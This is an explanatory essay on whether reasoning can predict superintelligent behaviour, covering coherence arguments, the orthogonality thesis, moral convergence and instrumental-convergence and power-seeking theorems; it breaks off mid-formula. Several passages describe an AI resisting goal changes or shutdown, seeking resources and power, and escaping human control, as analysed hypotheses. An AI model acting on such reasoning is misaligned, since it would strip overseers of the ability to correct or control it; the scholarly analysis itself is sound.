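# Can logic and mathematics settle what a superintelligence will do?

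## What it means to deduce what an agent will do

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually every cognitive domain. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a system in the 1960s as an "ultraintelligent machine", and philosophers and computer scientists have argued since about how it would behave. Because they have never had one to observe, much of the argument relies on reasoning alone. Writers start from what intelligence or an agent is and try to deduce what a very intelligent agent would do.

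Some writers think such reasoning can establish a great deal. The computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will have drives to improve themselves, to protect themselves and their goals, and to acquire resources. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it, so he allowed for exceptions. Morari (2026), in *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, allows none. He reasons that a system able to control the physical world needs an accurate model of it, that an accurate model includes the system's own dependence on its surroundings, and that concern for those surroundings follows. He concludes that the "paperclip maximizer", an imagined superintelligence whose only aim is to make paperclips, is "a logical contradiction". Both start from goal-directed intelligence but give opposite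 advice. Omohundro calls for careful design to prevent harm, while Morari sees the greater danger in failing to build a superintelligence. Morari is not alone in expecting intelligence itself to lead to good conduct. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, examines two arguments that a superintelligence must have morally adequate goals, and rejects both.

The opposite claim, that nobody can know anything about a superintelligence in advance, usually comes from Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The mathematician and novelist wrote there that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future" and that their extrapolations ended in "the unknowable". In a later mailing-list exchange, Vinge (1998, *Singularity*) made the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances,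 and he ranked several scenarios by likelihood. The economist Hanson (1998, *Singularity*) reported that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally.

Both claims are too vague to assess as they stand, because "behaviour" can mean one move or the result of a thousand moves, and to "know" it can mean having a proof or only a reasonable expectation.

### Agents, goals and utilities

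Suppose a machine has to carry a parcel across a city by noon. The machine is an *agent* because it takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions based on how it expects them to turn out. Delivering the parcel by noon is its *final goal*, something it pursues for its own sake. It also charges its battery, but only as a means to that goal.

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. Let delivery by noon count as 1, late delivery as 0.4 and loss of the parcel as 0. The motorway offers an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time and a 20 per cent chance of an accident that destroys the parcel, so its expected utility is 0.8. The side streets carry no risk of loss but make the courier late half the time, so their expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The courier therefore takes the motorway. A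 *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation it can meet, such as "take the side streets if the radio reports a jam, and otherwise take the motorway".

The courier is not a superintelligence, even if it plans routes better than any human. The online reference work Arbital, in its entry *Superintelligent*, reserves the word for a system that, in every cognitive domain, either beats all humans by a significant margin or performs as well as possible. The courier would have to be as good at physics, programming and persuasion as it is at planning routes. Even then, it would have limits. To take Arbital's example, a superintelligence might be unable to work out the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but no human should be able to predict whether its estimate will be too high or too low.

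How much we can deduce from a system's being intelligent depends on how we define intelligence. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it, and treats the destination as a free parameter. Under either definition, knowing that a system is intelligent doesn't tell an observer which goal it will pursue. Morari's wider definition also requires a system to integrate what it knows into what it does, so a machine that understood the damage it was doing and carried on regardless would be less than fully intelligent. He anticipates the charge that this definition guarantees his conclusion, and replies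 that he is only completing the definition his opponents already use. Even if he is right about the word, anyone making a forecast would still need to know whether the powerful machines people build will fit his definition.

### Deduction and induction

An observer who has watched the courier take the motorway on two hundred mornings will expect it to do so tomorrow. This is induction, an inference from observed cases to an unobserved one, and its conclusion can be false even if every observation was correct. Another observer might know the courier's utility function, the odds on each road, and that the courier always picks the option with the highest expected utility. This observer can deduce from these premises that the courier will take the motorway, and if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. A *deductive prediction* is a statement about what an agent will do that follows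 by valid inference from stated premises.

New information affects the inductive forecast and the deductive inference differently. News of roadworks can overturn the forecast even though all two hundred observations are still true. The deductive inference is still valid, but the news shows that one of its premises, the odds on the motorway, was wrong.

Logicians call an argument valid when no possible situation makes its premises true and its conclusion false, and sound when it is valid and its premises are true. Validity alone is easy to achieve. "Every superintelligence is kind; this machine is a superintelligence; so this machine is kind" is valid, and so is the same argument with "cruel" in place of "kind". Arguments in the literature also conflict. Omohundro argued that almost all systems will protect their utility functions from modification. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do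 Nothing, Eventually* (2016) uses a toy model of an intelligence that can modify its own utility function, and reaches the conclusion in its title. A machine that protects its goals so that it can keep pursuing them does not end up doing nothing, so the two conclusions cannot both be true of the same machine. If both arguments are valid, at least one has a premise that is false of that machine, and checking the steps will not show which.

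To predict something with a sound argument, a person must know that the premises are true, but people are usually only partly confident in each one. If a valid argument has premises with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it guarantees only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)]. With four premises that are each 90 per cent likely, that minimum is 60 per cent. A long derivation can therefore be free of error and still give weak support to its conclusion, though the conclusion may be more likely for other reasons.

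### Proofs about agents are conditional

A proof about agents typically has this form: for every agent, if it has such and such properties, then it does this. The best-known example is the utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent that compares gambles, and it assumes four things about the agent's preferences:

- The agent can rank any two gambles.
- Its rankings never run in a circle.
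- If it ranks three gambles in order, some mixture of the best and the worst is better than the middle one, and some other mixture is worse.
- Mixing two gambles with the same chance of a third leaves their order unchanged.

If an agent meets all four conditions, there is a utility function such that it always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. *If Anyone Builds It* gives a looser version that also covers beliefs, in which anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by a set of probabilities and a utility function. It also acknowledges that no finite mind is perfectly efficient. The theorem doesn't show that a particular machine meets the conditions, and it doesn't determine what the utility function values.

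An agent's utility function can determine what it will do. If the value of a late delivery in the courier's utility function rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the side streets have an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0.8 for the motorway. The courier then takes the side streets instead of the motorway, even though the roads, the odds and the logic haven't changed.

Bostrom's three ways of predicting what a superintelligence will do are all conditional. If its designers give it a goal that it keeps, it will pursue that goal. If engineers create it by copying a human brain, it may inherit human motives, provided that neither the copying nor later enhancement corrupts them. If some means are useful for a wide range of final goals, a superintelligence will probably seek those means even when nobody knows its goal.

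Proofs that prediction is impossible also depend on conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers an AI whose model of the world fits a known environment, and which is then told that certain features of that environment have changed, but not how. The paper proves that this AI is unpredictable in every context, because in the worst case it could interpret the change arbitrarily. The theorem does not cover every change of environment, and for other cases the paper derives bounds on what an observer can infer.

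### Four grades of prediction

An *action prediction* is about the particular act an agent will choose, such as a courier turning left at the second junction. An *outcome prediction* is about the result, whatever acts lead to it, such as the parcel arriving by noon. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, points out that a person playing against the chess program Stockfish 17 can't foresee its moves, since that would take at least equal skill at chess, but can easily foresee who will win. This prediction of the winner is inductive, because it rests on how strong chess programs have fared against people. Nobody has derived Stockfish's victory from the rules of the game.

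Other predictions concern a *tendency* across many agents or many cases. For example, couriers with different addresses will mostly charge their batteries before they set out. Omohundro's drives are claims of this kind, as is Bostrom's thesis that "many intelligent agents" are likely to pursue certain means. A tendency can hold even if one courier leaves with a flat battery, so it doesn't guarantee what the next courier will do.

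An *exclusion* states what will not happen. A courier with a top speed of 60 kilometres an hour will not cover 100 kilometres in an hour, however clever its planning. Arbital uses the example of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). A player who makes no mistakes can always avoid defeat, so even a superintelligence cannot beat such a player. This exclusion holds only within the rules of the game. In a real room, a superintelligence that badly wanted to win might sabotage its opponent, which the proof does not cover. Exclusions based on physics apply more widely. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who proposed to begin by working out which futures the laws of physics rule out. It also quotes an example from chemistry, that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents.

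Some exclusions are only probable. Suppose a human can see that policy π₁ would give a superintelligence more expected utility than policy π₀ (E[U | π₀] < E[U | π₁]). Arbital concludes that the superintelligence very likely won't follow π₀. It may not follow π₁ either, because there may be an even better policy that no human has thought of.

A limit on one grade need not limit the others. A person can be quite unsure which turns the courier will take and nearly certain that it will arrive, because many routes lead to the same address. Someone may also know that the courier will take the motorway without knowing whether a crash has closed it. Predicting outcomes from acts requires knowing how the surroundings will respond.

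The best-known limit on predicting superior minds is Vinge's principle, which holds that in a sufficiently complex domain one cannot predict the exact acts of an agent more capable than oneself. Yampolskiy, who offers a proof of a similar claim, confines it to predicting specific actions "precisely and consistently" and accepts that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. Bostrom similarly expects a superintelligence to pursue the means that serve most goals, but in ways that people could not foresee, since it might exploit physical phenomena that nobody has yet discovered. To show that a superintelligence is unknowable, as Vinge's early wording had it, one would need a limit on all four grades.

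### What a deductive prediction requires

Whatever its grade, a deductive prediction has four requirements.

- It needs true premises about the agent and its circumstances. These can fail because designers misjudge the goal that a system has acquired, or because the system has an option that is missing from the predictor's list. Definitions will not fill the gap if, as David Hume argued, no matter of fact follows from the relations between ideas alone.

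- It needs a derivation that leads from the premises to the prediction. The premises may leave the matter open, or the question may belong to a class that no single algorithm can always answer, as with the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. A derivation can also exist for decades before anyone finds it: only in 1982 did physicists prove, from rules of quantum mechanics familiar since the 1920s, that no device can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. In the case of superintelligence, Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, found the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom compelling but "primarily philosophical", and offered a formal model in which one can check the steps.

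- It needs enough computation to carry the derivation out. The work may take longer than the time left before the agent acts, or more computing power than anyone has. The rules of chess fix every consequence of every move, yet neither a human nor Stockfish can survey them all. Only a reasoner with *logical omniscience*, who knew every logical consequence of what it knew, could do without this requirement, and no real reasoner has it.

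- It needs a target that does not change in response to the prediction. An agent that learns of the forecast can treat it as one more fact to act on: if thieves read that the courier will take the motorway, and the courier learns that they have read it, the side streets may become the better choice.

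## Whether intelligence determines an agent's goals

Deducing what a superintelligence will do requires a premise about what it wants. If that premise followed from the meaning of "intelligence", we could know it without inspecting the machine. Some writers have tried to show from the mathematics of consistent choice that a capable enough agent must pursue goals, and others have tried to show from moral philosophy that those goals must be good.

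### The axioms of rational choice

The mathematical argument starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. *Completeness* requires that, for any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* rules out circular rankings, and *continuity* and *independence* constrain how the agent ranks mixtures of gambles. Much of the later dispute is about completeness, because an agent that violates even one axiom cannot maximise expected utility.

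The numbers in a utility function come from the agent's own preferences. The courier's 0.4 for a late delivery means that it is indifferent between a certain late delivery and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of delivery by noon and a 60 per cent chance of losing the parcel. To measure this utility, someone could raise the chance of delivery by noon from zero until the courier stopped preferring the certain late delivery. If there are ten possible outcomes, ten such numbers determine the agent's preference between any two of the infinitely many gambles over them.

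### Money pumps and completeness

People usually expect a capable agent to satisfy the axioms because an agent that breaks them can lose things it values and get nothing in return. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money for any swap it likes. It starts with A and 10 units. A trader offers C in return for A and 1 unit, and the agent accepts because it prefers C to A. The trader then offers B for C and 1 unit, then A for B and 1 unit. The agent accepts both, and now it has A again but only 7 units. Each further cycle costs it another 3. Philosophers call this a money pump.

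This pump works because the agent considers each offer on its own. If the agent knows that the trader will make these three offers and leave at the first refusal, it can reason backwards from the last one. At the third offer it would swap B for A, so accepting the second means ending with A and 7 units, while refusing means keeping C and 9 units. It prefers C to A, so it refuses the second offer and the trader leaves. The agent has paid 1 unit for something it prefers to what it had. More elaborate pumps are designed to exploit agents that know every offer in advance, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book in 2022 with a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms.

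Writers on AI safety have used money pumps to predict how a superintelligence would behave, in what is known as the coherence argument. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) summarises the argument before criticising it. According to this argument, a superintelligence could spot any exploitable inconsistency in itself that people could spot, and would remove it if that was worth the trouble. People should therefore expect the superintelligence to look to them like a maximiser of expected utility.

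Elliott Thornley (2023), writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that no theorem connects expected utility with avoiding losses in the way this argument needs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses. Dutch book arguments are about guaranteed losses, but they show only that an agent's degrees of belief must obey certain rules of probability, and they put no limit on its preferences. The complete class theorem is about policies that no other policy beats, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Money pumps are not theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how an agent responds to a series of offers.

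Thornley's main target is completeness. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will choose either pot if it gets an extra dollar. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with one violates completeness.

Gaps in an agent's preferences seem to expose it to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it with less than it started with. The owner of an egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. But the owner's preferences didn't require either swap, and the owner can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. After the first swap, an owner who follows this policy keeps the album, because the egg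 alone is worse than the egg and the dollar.

Thornley also argues that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it reasons backwards. Suppose the policy forbids Y because Y is worse than the rejected X, and leaves only Z, which the agent likes even less than Y. Then Z is also worse than X. Since rejecting X could only lead to something worse, the agent would not have rejected it. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they cannot show that an agent with incomplete preferences must satisfy those axioms either.

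Defenders of the coherence argument reply that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, since mathematicians have proved that agents which avoid particular kinds of loss have particular properties. They also ask for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with preferential gaps. The reply about definitions does not show that Thornley's policy fails. The request for an example is reasonable, but Thornley's objection doesn't depend on superintelligences actually having gaps. If an agent can keep its gaps without losing anything, it can be clever enough to avoid losses and still not maximise expected utility.

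### Maximising some utility function excludes nothing

Shah's criticism applies even if the coherence argument succeeds. For any policy, there is a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the policy selects act a after history h, and 0 if it does not. An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, which is the highest possible score, so it maximises U. Similarly, any single sequence of acts maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to the history that occurred and 0 to every other. By this standard, even the victim of the money pump is a maximiser, because its utility function assigns 1 only to the history in which it trades in circles until its money is gone.

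Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the act whose name begins with the letter A. Both maximise a utility function, but neither is pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concludes that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence. An agent with 10 available acts at each of 100 steps can produce 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences. For each sequence, there is a utility function that ranks it first, so a forecaster who knows only that the agent maximises some utility function cannot rule out any of them.

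Thornley holds that an agent with preferential gaps cannot be an expected-utility maximiser, and Shah holds that every agent is one. These claims are compatible because Thornley and Shah count different things as outcomes. Thornley treats the album as the same outcome whatever came before it, while Shah allows getting the album after refusing the egg to be a different outcome from getting the album alone. The axioms rule out some behaviour if outcomes are snapshots of the world at one time, but none if outcomes are whole histories. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI's utility function will be about snapshots. Such a function would leave out things people care about, such as whether someone has kept a promise, which depends on what they said earlier.

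Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. That connection may be simplicity. The twitching robot's utility function has to list every twitch, so it is as long as the behaviour it describes and predicts nothing further. A goal such as "deliver the parcel by noon" is short and predicts what the courier will do on roads it has never seen. Shah concedes that an agent containing an explicit utility function will probably behave as if it had a goal, because a function that engineers can write down must be fairly simple.

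Others look to the pressures that shape an agent. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) defends the weaker claim that agents tend to become goal-directed, not that they must. A common reply to Shah is that training which grades an AI on later results will penalise running in circles, even if some peculiar utility function would rank circles as the best result. This may well be correct, and Shah himself expected people to have reasons for building goal-directed systems. But the reply adds a premise about how people build AI, which does not follow from the concept of intelligence.

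Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, proposes an informal test under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, a machine that ends up making ice cream in all circumstances has ice cream among its goals. The courier passes this test and the twitching robot fails it. Applying the test requires knowing what the machine would do from different starting positions.

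### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. Bostrom, who named the thesis, argues that the search for effective plans can serve any purpose, including counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows for exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

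Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a superintelligence could learn everything there is to know without having to change its goals. Bostrom accepts this support but does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might also be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires.

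Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in the richer sense that some philosophers use. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but observes that the man could still be excellent at planning and prediction.

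Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of becoming much less efficient. Others are so complicated that they would cripple any agent that had them, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He claims that, apart from these exceptions, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal.

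Armstrong's argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal its designers connect to it, so it can be given any goal whose achievement a signal can measure. No computer could carry out AIXI's calculations, so Armstrong imagines giving something like it the task of designing an agent that could exist in the real world and would pursue a goal G. If this designer could succeed, a real agent with goal G is possible. Anyone who thinks that no such agent could exist must believe that the designer would fail, and that a human society with enormous resources would also fail after a million years of trying. Armstrong finds these commitments extraordinary. They make the denial look less plausible, but an opponent can accept them, because the thought experiment doesn't independently prove that the designer would succeed.

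Armstrong's more practical argument concerns machines that people could actually build. Suppose engineers had an "oracle", a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. They could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G, which would ask the oracle what each available act would lead to and choose the one that best served G. Together the two would form a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who rejects the orthogonality thesis must therefore claim that nobody can build such an oracle, or that nobody can connect one to the wrong goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point in the discussion under Armstrong's 2012 post *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence*. He argued that if only one goal is compatible with superintelligence, it must be mysteriously impossible to build a system that generates possible acts, predicts their results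 and selects among them by any other goal.

### Possible combinations and likely ones

The orthogonality thesis implies that a superintelligent agent could have a given goal, but not that superintelligence and having that goal are statistically independent. Learning that an agent is superintelligent could therefore still change the probability that it has the goal. Bostrom's description of intelligence and goals as two axes along which agents "can freely vary" makes it easy to confuse possibility with statistical independence.

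The orthogonality thesis is enough to refute the claim that a superintelligence must be good, but it doesn't support the claim that one will probably be bad. That second claim needs evidence about how people build such machines. The thesis could be true if, out of a thousand superintelligences, 999 cared about human welfare and one cared only about paperclips, and it could equally be true if the numbers were reversed. András Kornai's *Bounding the impact of AGI* (2014) adds that intelligence and goals are not independent in people, since a person's choice of career is a fair guide to their general intelligence.

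Both defenders of the thesis are cautious about how it applies in practice. Bostrom says in a footnote that it might be hard in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings. Armstrong says that his arguments do not prove the thesis for machines people could build, though they make it more likely. For those machines, he tries to show only that high intelligence constrains final goals very little.

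Wei Dai, another participant in the 2012 discussion, suggested why far fewer goals might be feasible for a superintelligence than are possible in principle. The only practical way to build one might be to evolve it, or to copy the smartest humans and let the copies modify themselves. The method might then severely restrict its goals, even though other goals would be compatible with the same intelligence. Armstrong distinguishes two possible outcomes. *Incompleteness* means that no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals from certain large categories. *Convergence* means that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. He thinks convergence very unlikely, because designers who foresaw it would do all they could to prevent it, and because methods that fail to produce the intended goal might just as easily lead to many different goals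 as to a single one. He grants that his arguments are weaker against incompleteness.

### Whether reason supplies moral goals

The boldest form of convergence is moral. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that any agent who acts for a purpose must, on pain of contradicting itself, respect the freedom and well-being of every other such agent. He called this the principle of generic consistency. Kornai proposes to use it as a deductive limit on AI. No superintelligence can square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its utility function, because mathematicians have proved the task impossible. If Gewirth's argument were equally conclusive, the orthogonality thesis would fail for every machine capable of following it. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

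1. I do X voluntarily for some purpose E.
2. E is good, by my own standard of "good".
3. Whatever my purpose is, I need freedom and well-being in order to act.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them.
6. Other agents with purposes have the same right to theirs.
7. Every agent with purposes therefore has a right to freedom and well-being.

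The early steps require only that the courier has a purpose and needs a charged battery and freedom of movement to achieve it. Step 5 is harder to justify because it turns a need into a right. Someone who believes there are no rights or duties can agree that the courier needs a charged battery but deny that anyone has a duty to provide one. The amoralist, who claims rights for himself but grants them to nobody else, disputes step 6. Even without claiming any rights, the courier could accept that a rival courier has just as much reason to want a full battery and still take the last charging point.

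Gewirth replied to both opponents at length, and philosophers remain divided. Kornai quotes E. J. Bond's complaint that the argument reduces moral evil "to logical error". He accepts the description and hopes to show that wickedness is a kind of incompetence. He also quotes Kai Nielsen, who was sure that the thesis "just has to be wrong" and that the remaining task was to find the mistake.

Gewirth's argument does not yet meet Kornai's own standard for use. He estimates that safety from an existential threat allows no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. From three errors that went undetected at first, he calculates that published mathematics and physics have an error rate of at least one in a million papers. Gewirth's argument takes 380 pages of ordinary prose, so Kornai wants a computer to check a formal version of it. He compares this to the computer verification of a 255-page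 proof in group theory, which took 15 people, many of them part-time, six years, even though mathematicians write in far more regular language than philosophers do. His claim that the argument would bind an AI explicitly depends on this verification succeeding.

Kornai lists several difficulties that would remain even if the proof were verified. A machine might not recognise human beings as agents with purposes, much as few people extend rights to earthworms. A loose coalition of machines might deny that it contains any single "I" to which step 1 could apply. A machine might see the contradiction in its conduct and carry on, as people do every day. Kornai cites Robert Nozick's observation that philosophers can offer only rational reasons for being rational.

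Gewirth's principle is related to Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which requires an agent to act only on rules that it could will everyone to follow. In his 2010 paper on the singularity, the prospect of machines that design ever more intelligent machines, David Chalmers considered the Kantian view that a fully rational being would also be moral. He contrasted it with the Humean view that values are independent of rationality, so even a supremely rational machine could have terrible values. If the Kantian view is right, superintelligence might be safer, but only if the process that makes a machine good at prediction and planning also makes it rational in Kant's sense. Bostrom deliberately defines intelligence in a way that leaves this open. He accepts that there may be moral facts that motivate every fully rational agent, but points out that a machine could be dangerous without being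 fully rational.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the standard case for existential risk from AI relies on both this narrow definition of intelligence and a broader one. The premise that machines will surpass people and escape their control is plausible, they say, only if "intelligence" means general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. But the premise that intelligence is compatible with any goal requires a purely instrumental sense of the word, meaning skill at finding means. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid.

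A defender can answer by using the instrumental notion of intelligence throughout. The question is then whether skill at finding means, in every domain, is enough to overpower human beings. Such skill seems to be enough for a great deal, since science, engineering and persuasion are all means to other ends. A machine might also need to think about goals, including its own, to plan well. But thinking about a goal doesn't oblige an agent to give it up. An agent that reflects on its goal of making paperclips will judge the goal by some standard, and if its only standard is the number of paperclips, it will approve of the goal.

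### Three premises behind moral convergence

Some believers in moral convergence rely on Gewirth or Kant, but a more common argument has three premises: moral truths exist, more intelligent agents discover them, and discovering them motivates those agents to act on them.

J. L. Mackie denied the first premise. His "error theory" holds that ordinary moral claims are mistaken because they presuppose objective values, which do not exist. If he was right, there is no moral truth for superintelligences to converge on. Their makers could still give them kind goals, but nobody could infer those goals from their intelligence.

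The second premise draws on a comparison with mathematics, where competent people who work on the same problem tend to reach the same answer. But mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. Bostrom mentions that fully grasping moral facts may require some faculty besides instrumental reason, and a machine might lack it. Or morality may arise from dealings between agents of comparable strength, in which case a machine with no equals might never discover it. If the second premise is false, a superintelligence could be brilliant at physics and ignorant of ethics.

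Followers of Hume reject the third premise. In the 2012 discussion, one commenter agreed that no designer could make a working machine that believed 1 + 1 = 3, but pointed out that the same knowledge can serve opposite goals. A robot that maps its surroundings as it moves can use its maps to rescue people or to hunt them. Moral knowledge might be similar, since a machine that knew what people find painful could spare them or torture them. Even if moral knowledge motivates an agent somewhat, stronger desires could outweigh it, so the premise has to be that moral knowledge motivates the agent more strongly than anything else it wants. If that premise is false, a superintelligence could know what is right and do something else.

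If each of the three premises is 80 per cent likely, the probability that all three are true is at least 40 per cent. If the premises are also independent, it is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent.

Even if all three premises are true, the result may not be what people hope for. Kornai admits that a machine might consider it morally best to wipe out all of humanity except one family and start again, as in the story of Noah. A superintelligence might also do irreparable harm before its moral education was complete. Armstrong argues in his 2012 post that if every superintelligence inevitably converges on the true morality, its creators cannot prevent this and so cannot control it. Some moral realists would be content with that, but Armstrong reports that others believe in both convergence and human control and have not noticed the conflict.

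Moral convergence would not rule out a dangerous paperclip maximiser either, even if greater intelligence would eventually change its goal. As another commenter on the post remarked, a paperclip maximiser that foresaw this change would stop improving itself just before it happened. It would need to know where that point lay, but if it did, moral convergence could be true of every superintelligence and the most capable machine in the world might still aim only to make paperclips.

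## Whether different goals lead to the same means

Even if intelligence does not determine an agent's final goal, people may be able to predict some of the means it will use. Almost every plan needs energy, and a switched-off machine cannot carry out any. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means.

### The informal argument

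The reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom share has roughly this form:

1. A superintelligence has a final goal that it can still advance in the future.
2. For a wide range of such goals and situations, it is more likely to achieve the goal if it continues to exist, keeps the goal, becomes more capable and controls more resources.
3. A superintelligence recognises what would help it to achieve its goal, and pursues it.
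4. Many superintelligences with different final goals will therefore pursue these four means.

On this argument, a machine can have a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. A courier robot, for example, has a reason to stay out of the scrapyard until it has delivered its parcel. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal to collecting stamps, since it would then probably not deliver the parcel. Bostrom thinks keeping the goal is even more fundamental than survival, especially for software, because an exact copy with the same goal could carry on the work. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He observes that people have no drive to fill in their tax returns, although doing so saves most of them from trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

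Bostrom also describes exceptions, in which an agent might change its own goals. If others can inspect its goals, the agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that they will trust it in a deal. It might also delete part of its utility function if that part is likely to be worth less than the resources needed to store it.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the money less than the time it would take to get it. Whether an agent should pursue something depends on the drawbacks, the chance of failure and the alternatives. If an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to develop advanced technology would be irrational. Some people reply that a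 superintelligence could get wealth and technology with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. He is right, but the assumption may be modest, because an agent that can obtain a resource in a second gives up less of almost anything else than an agent that needs ten years.

The philosopher Thorstad (2024) adds in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that agents can pursue something without pursuing it very far. He hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The four premises therefore do not imply that a superintelligence would take power from humanity. That conclusion also requires the claim that it would seek resources or power to a catastrophic degree.

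The milk example is compatible with instrumental convergence, which is a claim about a tendency. Deriving a tendency mathematically requires specifying how common different goals are.

### The left-right example

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published theorems about how often seeking power is the best policy. A small example illustrates the main idea. An agent at a junction can go left to outcome A, or right to a second junction, where it can choose B or C. Each outcome has a reward, and the agent wants the highest one.

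Suppose the three rewards come independently from the same continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Ties then have probability zero, and each outcome has a 1/3 chance of being the best. The agent should go left only if A is the best, so right is the better choice with probability 2/3. If the right-hand path led to nine outcomes instead of two, the probability would be 9/10. This calculation doesn't depend on what A, B and C are. The rewards don't have to be independent either, as long as swapping the labels on the outcomes leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

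Suppose A has a reward of 0.9, while B and C are still uniform between 0 and 1. Going right is better only if B or C exceeds 0.9. Both fall short with probability 0.9² = 0.81, so going right is better with probability 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The prediction has reversed, although the paths and the number of options are the same.

More generally, if A has reward *a*, right is best with probability 1 − *a*². Averaging this over every value of *a* from 0 to 1 gives 2/3 again, but right is the more likely choice only when *a* is below about 0.71. More outcomes on the right can make up for a higher reward on the left. If A's reward is 0.9, the agent is more likely to go right only when that path has at least seven outcomes, since 1 − 0.9⁷ is about 0.52. The figure of 2/3 therefore depends on the assumed distribution of goals as well as on the number of options.

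### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues start with any distribution of rewards, consider every way of moving the rewards among the outcomes, and count how many of the resulting distributions make each act more likely to be best. In the example, the reward of 0.9 can belong to A, B or C. If it belongs to A, right is best with probability 0.19. If it belongs to B or C, right is best with probability 0.905. Right is therefore more likely to be best in two of the three versions. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any starting distribution, right is more likely to be best in at least as many versions as left is. The theorem does not determine which version describes a particular agent. If A is known to be worth 0.9 to the agent, the minority version applies, and left is more likely to be best.

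The general setting is a *Markov decision process*, a model in which an agent moves from state to state, its next state depends only on its present state and its act, and each state carries a reward. Later rewards count for less, according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues define the power of being in state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

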